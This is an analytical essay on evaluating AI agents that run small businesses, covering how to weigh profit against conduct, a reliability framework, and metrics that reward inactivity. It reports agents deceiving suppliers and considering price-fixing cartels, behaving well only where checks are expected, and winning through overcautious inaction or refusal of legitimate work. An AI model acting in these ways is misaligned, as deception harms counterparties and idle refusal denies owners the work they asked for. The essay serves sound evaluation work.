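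These failures need different remedies. The café needs new evidence, for instance from opening late for a few weeks. Invoices need to be checked against what customers ordered and received, or the owner can count money received instead. To tell which kind of failure has occurred, the evaluator can look at runs in which the agent had no reason to pursue the measure. If invoices matched completed work in those runs, the measure was sound until it became a target.

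### Should the agent know how it is scored?

An agent that isn't told the scoring rule has to guess what its owner wants, and its score partly depends on that guess. For example, it may build up stock for a second year that the evaluator never intended to run. Telling every agent the rule makes the comparison fairer.

It also gives agents something to exploit, especially if the instructions apply pressure. Andon Labs urges agents in Vending-Bench 2 to do whatever it takes to increase their balance. According to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the arena's instructions also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown. Misconduct under such instructions is useful evidence of what an agent may do under pressure, but an owner who would never give such instructions should probably expect less misconduct.

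The evaluator could announce rules of conduct along with the score, though an agent may then follow them only where it expects a check. In one case, Opus 4.8 declined to join a price-fixing cartel because doing so was risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 also avoided the cartel, but wrote that ethics and integrity mattered more to it than short-term gains, a reason that would still apply if nobody was checking. A model's written reasoning doesn't prove its motives, so this is only weak evidence about how either model would behave unobserved.

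It seems best to tell the agent the goal and the rules of conduct, but not which messages someone will check or when. An evaluator who can do many runs can also test how disclosing more affects the agent's conduct. In a hypothetical trial, the agent gets the exact scoring formula in 50 runs and only the goal and the rules in another 50. If serious deceptions occur in 20 of the first group and 5 of the second, knowing the formula has made the agent's conduct worse, and the evaluator should interpret its profit in the first group with that in mind.

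### Four ways to combine profit and conduct

Suppose run A earns $900 and includes one serious deception, while run B earns $400 and includes none. Which run is better? (All the runs in this part are invented.)

A weighted sum puts a price on each deception:

score = profit − price per serious deception × number of serious deceptions

Run A wins only if the price is below $500. This method suits minor faults, such as late deliveries, for which an owner can estimate a cost. Its drawback for serious deceptions is that enough profit can make up for any number of them. Even at a price of $2,000, a run that earned $2,500 with one deception would beat run B by $100. An owner who doesn't want to name a price can publish the $500 break-even point and let readers decide whether the price should be higher or lower.

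With a minimum standard of conduct, evaluators exclude run A and compare profit only among the runs that pass. This is closer to how most employers treat fraud. However, dropping the bad runs can inflate the average of an agent that cheats when business is difficult. Suppose an honest agent has ten runs and earns $1,000 in each of five easy markets and $200 in each of five hard ones, an average of $600. A second agent gets the same results in the easy markets but cheats in four of the hard ones. Its six clean runs average $867, so it appears to run the business better than the honest agent.

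If each disqualified run counts as zero, the second agent's average falls to $520, below the honest agent's. This penalty works only when honest agents make money. If they lose money, a score of zero rewards cheating, and it would be better to disqualify the agent entirely. Passing the standard in a handful of runs also proves little. An agent with no serious deception in five runs could still seriously deceive someone in up to 45% of runs, based on a 95% upper confidence limit.

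The third method comes from clinical trials. In a trial of a heart drug, a simple count of events gives a death and a hospital admission the same weight. Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the win ratio in 2012 to put the gravest outcome first. Statisticians pair every patient who took the drug with every patient who didn't. They compare each pair on death first, and on time in hospital only if death doesn't settle which patient did better. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better, divided by the number in which the untreated patient did better.

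For shopkeeping agents, the first comparison could be the number of serious deceptions and the second profit. Suppose agent X has three runs that earn $900, $700 and $600, with one serious deception in the $900 run. Agent Y's three runs are all clean and earn $650, $400 and $300. This makes nine pairs:

| Agent X's run | Against $650 | Against $400 | Against $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900, one deception | Loses on conduct | Loses on conduct | Loses on conduct |
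| $700, clean | Wins on profit | Wins on profit | Wins on profit |
| $600, clean | Loses on profit | Wins on profit | Wins on profit |

Agent X has five wins and four losses, a win ratio of 1.25. If only profit counted, it would have eight wins and one loss, a ratio of 8.

The win ratio requires a ranking of outcomes by seriousness, but not a dollar value for a deception. It ignores the size of differences, so a lead of $1 counts as much as a lead of $500, and a run with one deception loses to a clean run just as a run with fifty does. It can also produce circular rankings. For example, if agent A has clean runs earning $200, $400 and $900, agent B has clean runs earning $100, $600 and $800, and agent C has clean runs earning $300, $500 and $700, then A beats B in five of nine pairs, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, although all three average $500. The method is therefore more useful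 for comparing a new agent with the current one than for ranking twenty agents.

The last option is a profile, which reports each measure separately and gives no total. A profile can sometimes show which agent is best without any weights. In the table of vending agents, GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance and is the only one that didn't lie to suppliers, so it ranks first under any sensible weighting of those two measures. The choice between GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 is harder, because the table doesn't show how often either lied. A good profile gives the number of times something happened and the number of opportunities for it, such as four lies in 60 negotiations, along with the uncertainty of each figure.

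### A reliability score that leaves out safety

Rabanser and colleagues use both a total and a separate standard in their framework for the reliability of AI agents. It has twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency covers whether an agent gets similar results, in similar ways and at similar cost, when it repeats a task. Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its success. Robustness covers how well it copes with faults, changes in its environment and reworded instructions. The overall score is a plain average of these three:

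reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

An agent with 0.60, 0.80 and 0.94 (invented figures) would score 0.78. The fourth group, safety, stays out of the average and has its own formula:

safety = 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations

A language model judges whether the agent broke a rule, for example by leaking personal data or deleting something it shouldn't. Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one.

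Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They treat any decline in safety as breaching a hard constraint, so no gain in consistency can offset it. Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, which documents the same framework, adds that breaking a rule differs in kind from performing a task unreliably.

The argument about averages applies to the safety score too. An agent with a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one with a minor violation in 4% of tasks. Scoring safety separately prevents good performance from offsetting a catastrophe, but a catastrophe and a few minor violations can still produce the same safety score, so the evaluator should list serious violations individually.

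The reliability score also has to appear beside a completion rate, because an agent that fails every task, and says each time that it will fail, has perfect outcome consistency and perfect predictability. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured reliability independently of ability. This let them show their main result, that reliability improved only slightly across 15 models released over 24 months, although the models became considerably more capable.

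Seemingly small choices within such a score can matter a lot. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, the paper's formula for outcome consistency gives (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The formula on Princeton HAL's page gives 0, because it compares the variation between attempts with a maximum that any mixture of successes and failures exceeds. Anyone who publishes a combined score should therefore also publish its exact formula and its parts.

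### The case for a single number

An owner who can hire only one agent to run a shop has to weigh the measures against each other. Combining them into a single score makes the weighting open. It also makes it harder for a developer to advertise only the measure that looks best. If two equally good agents are compared on eight unrelated measures, the chance that each leads on at least one is over 99%, so both developers can usually claim a lead. At most one can do so if a single score is fixed before the run. The score can also show whether an agent is better this year than last.

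Accountability comes from fixing the rule in advance, and the rule doesn't have to be a sum. An owner could write before the run: "We will reject any agent with a serious deception, and choose the most profitable of the rest, provided it fills at least 60% of staff requests." This rule gives as definite a decision as a total would, and everyone can see why an agent lost. A total also moves the hard judgement into the weights, where few readers will look for it. If the owner does want a total, recalculating it with several sets of weights would show how secure the winner's lead is. The lead is small if a different agent wins when the penalty for a deception rises from $450 to $550.

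For most shops, it would be reasonable to set a minimum standard for serious misconduct, apply a penalty for minor faults, and publish a full profile of the measures alongside the result. The minimum standard should also require the agent to do some work.

### When doing nothing scores well

GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first in Make Me a Million-Bench without making a sale, shows why. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per business on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away customers because it read the rule on delivery within 24 hours too strictly. Andon Labs said the agent had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that the company thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, in which case the agent's caution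 won partly by luck.

Almost all of the agents at Bottleneck Labs chose to sleep for most of the experiment, and one, Muse, slept for over 40 of the 72 hours. A sleeping agent makes no unauthorised payments, tells no lies and needs no corrections. Several measures used for agents improve when the agent does nothing, so each should be reported with another that gets worse when the agent stops working.

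| Measure | How inactivity improves it | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit over a few days | The agent spends nothing | Sales to real customers |
| Time to first serious failure | The agent takes no risks | Requests handled before the failure |
| Interventions per hour | There is nothing to correct | Share of the goal completed |
| Commitments kept | The agent promises little | Requests turned down |
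| Deceptions per run | The agent talks to nobody | Number of negotiations |

Refusing everything is a less obvious form of inactivity. The GPT agent that took over the Stockholm café from Gemini was much harder to fool, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to a claimed 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer might have been a good investment, though nobody knows whether it would have paid off. An owner who counted only how often people fooled the agent would see a clear improvement. The owner could send the agent a mix of good and bad offers and count how many good ones it refused and how many bad ones it accepted, to learn whether it had become a better judge of offers or had simply started saying no.
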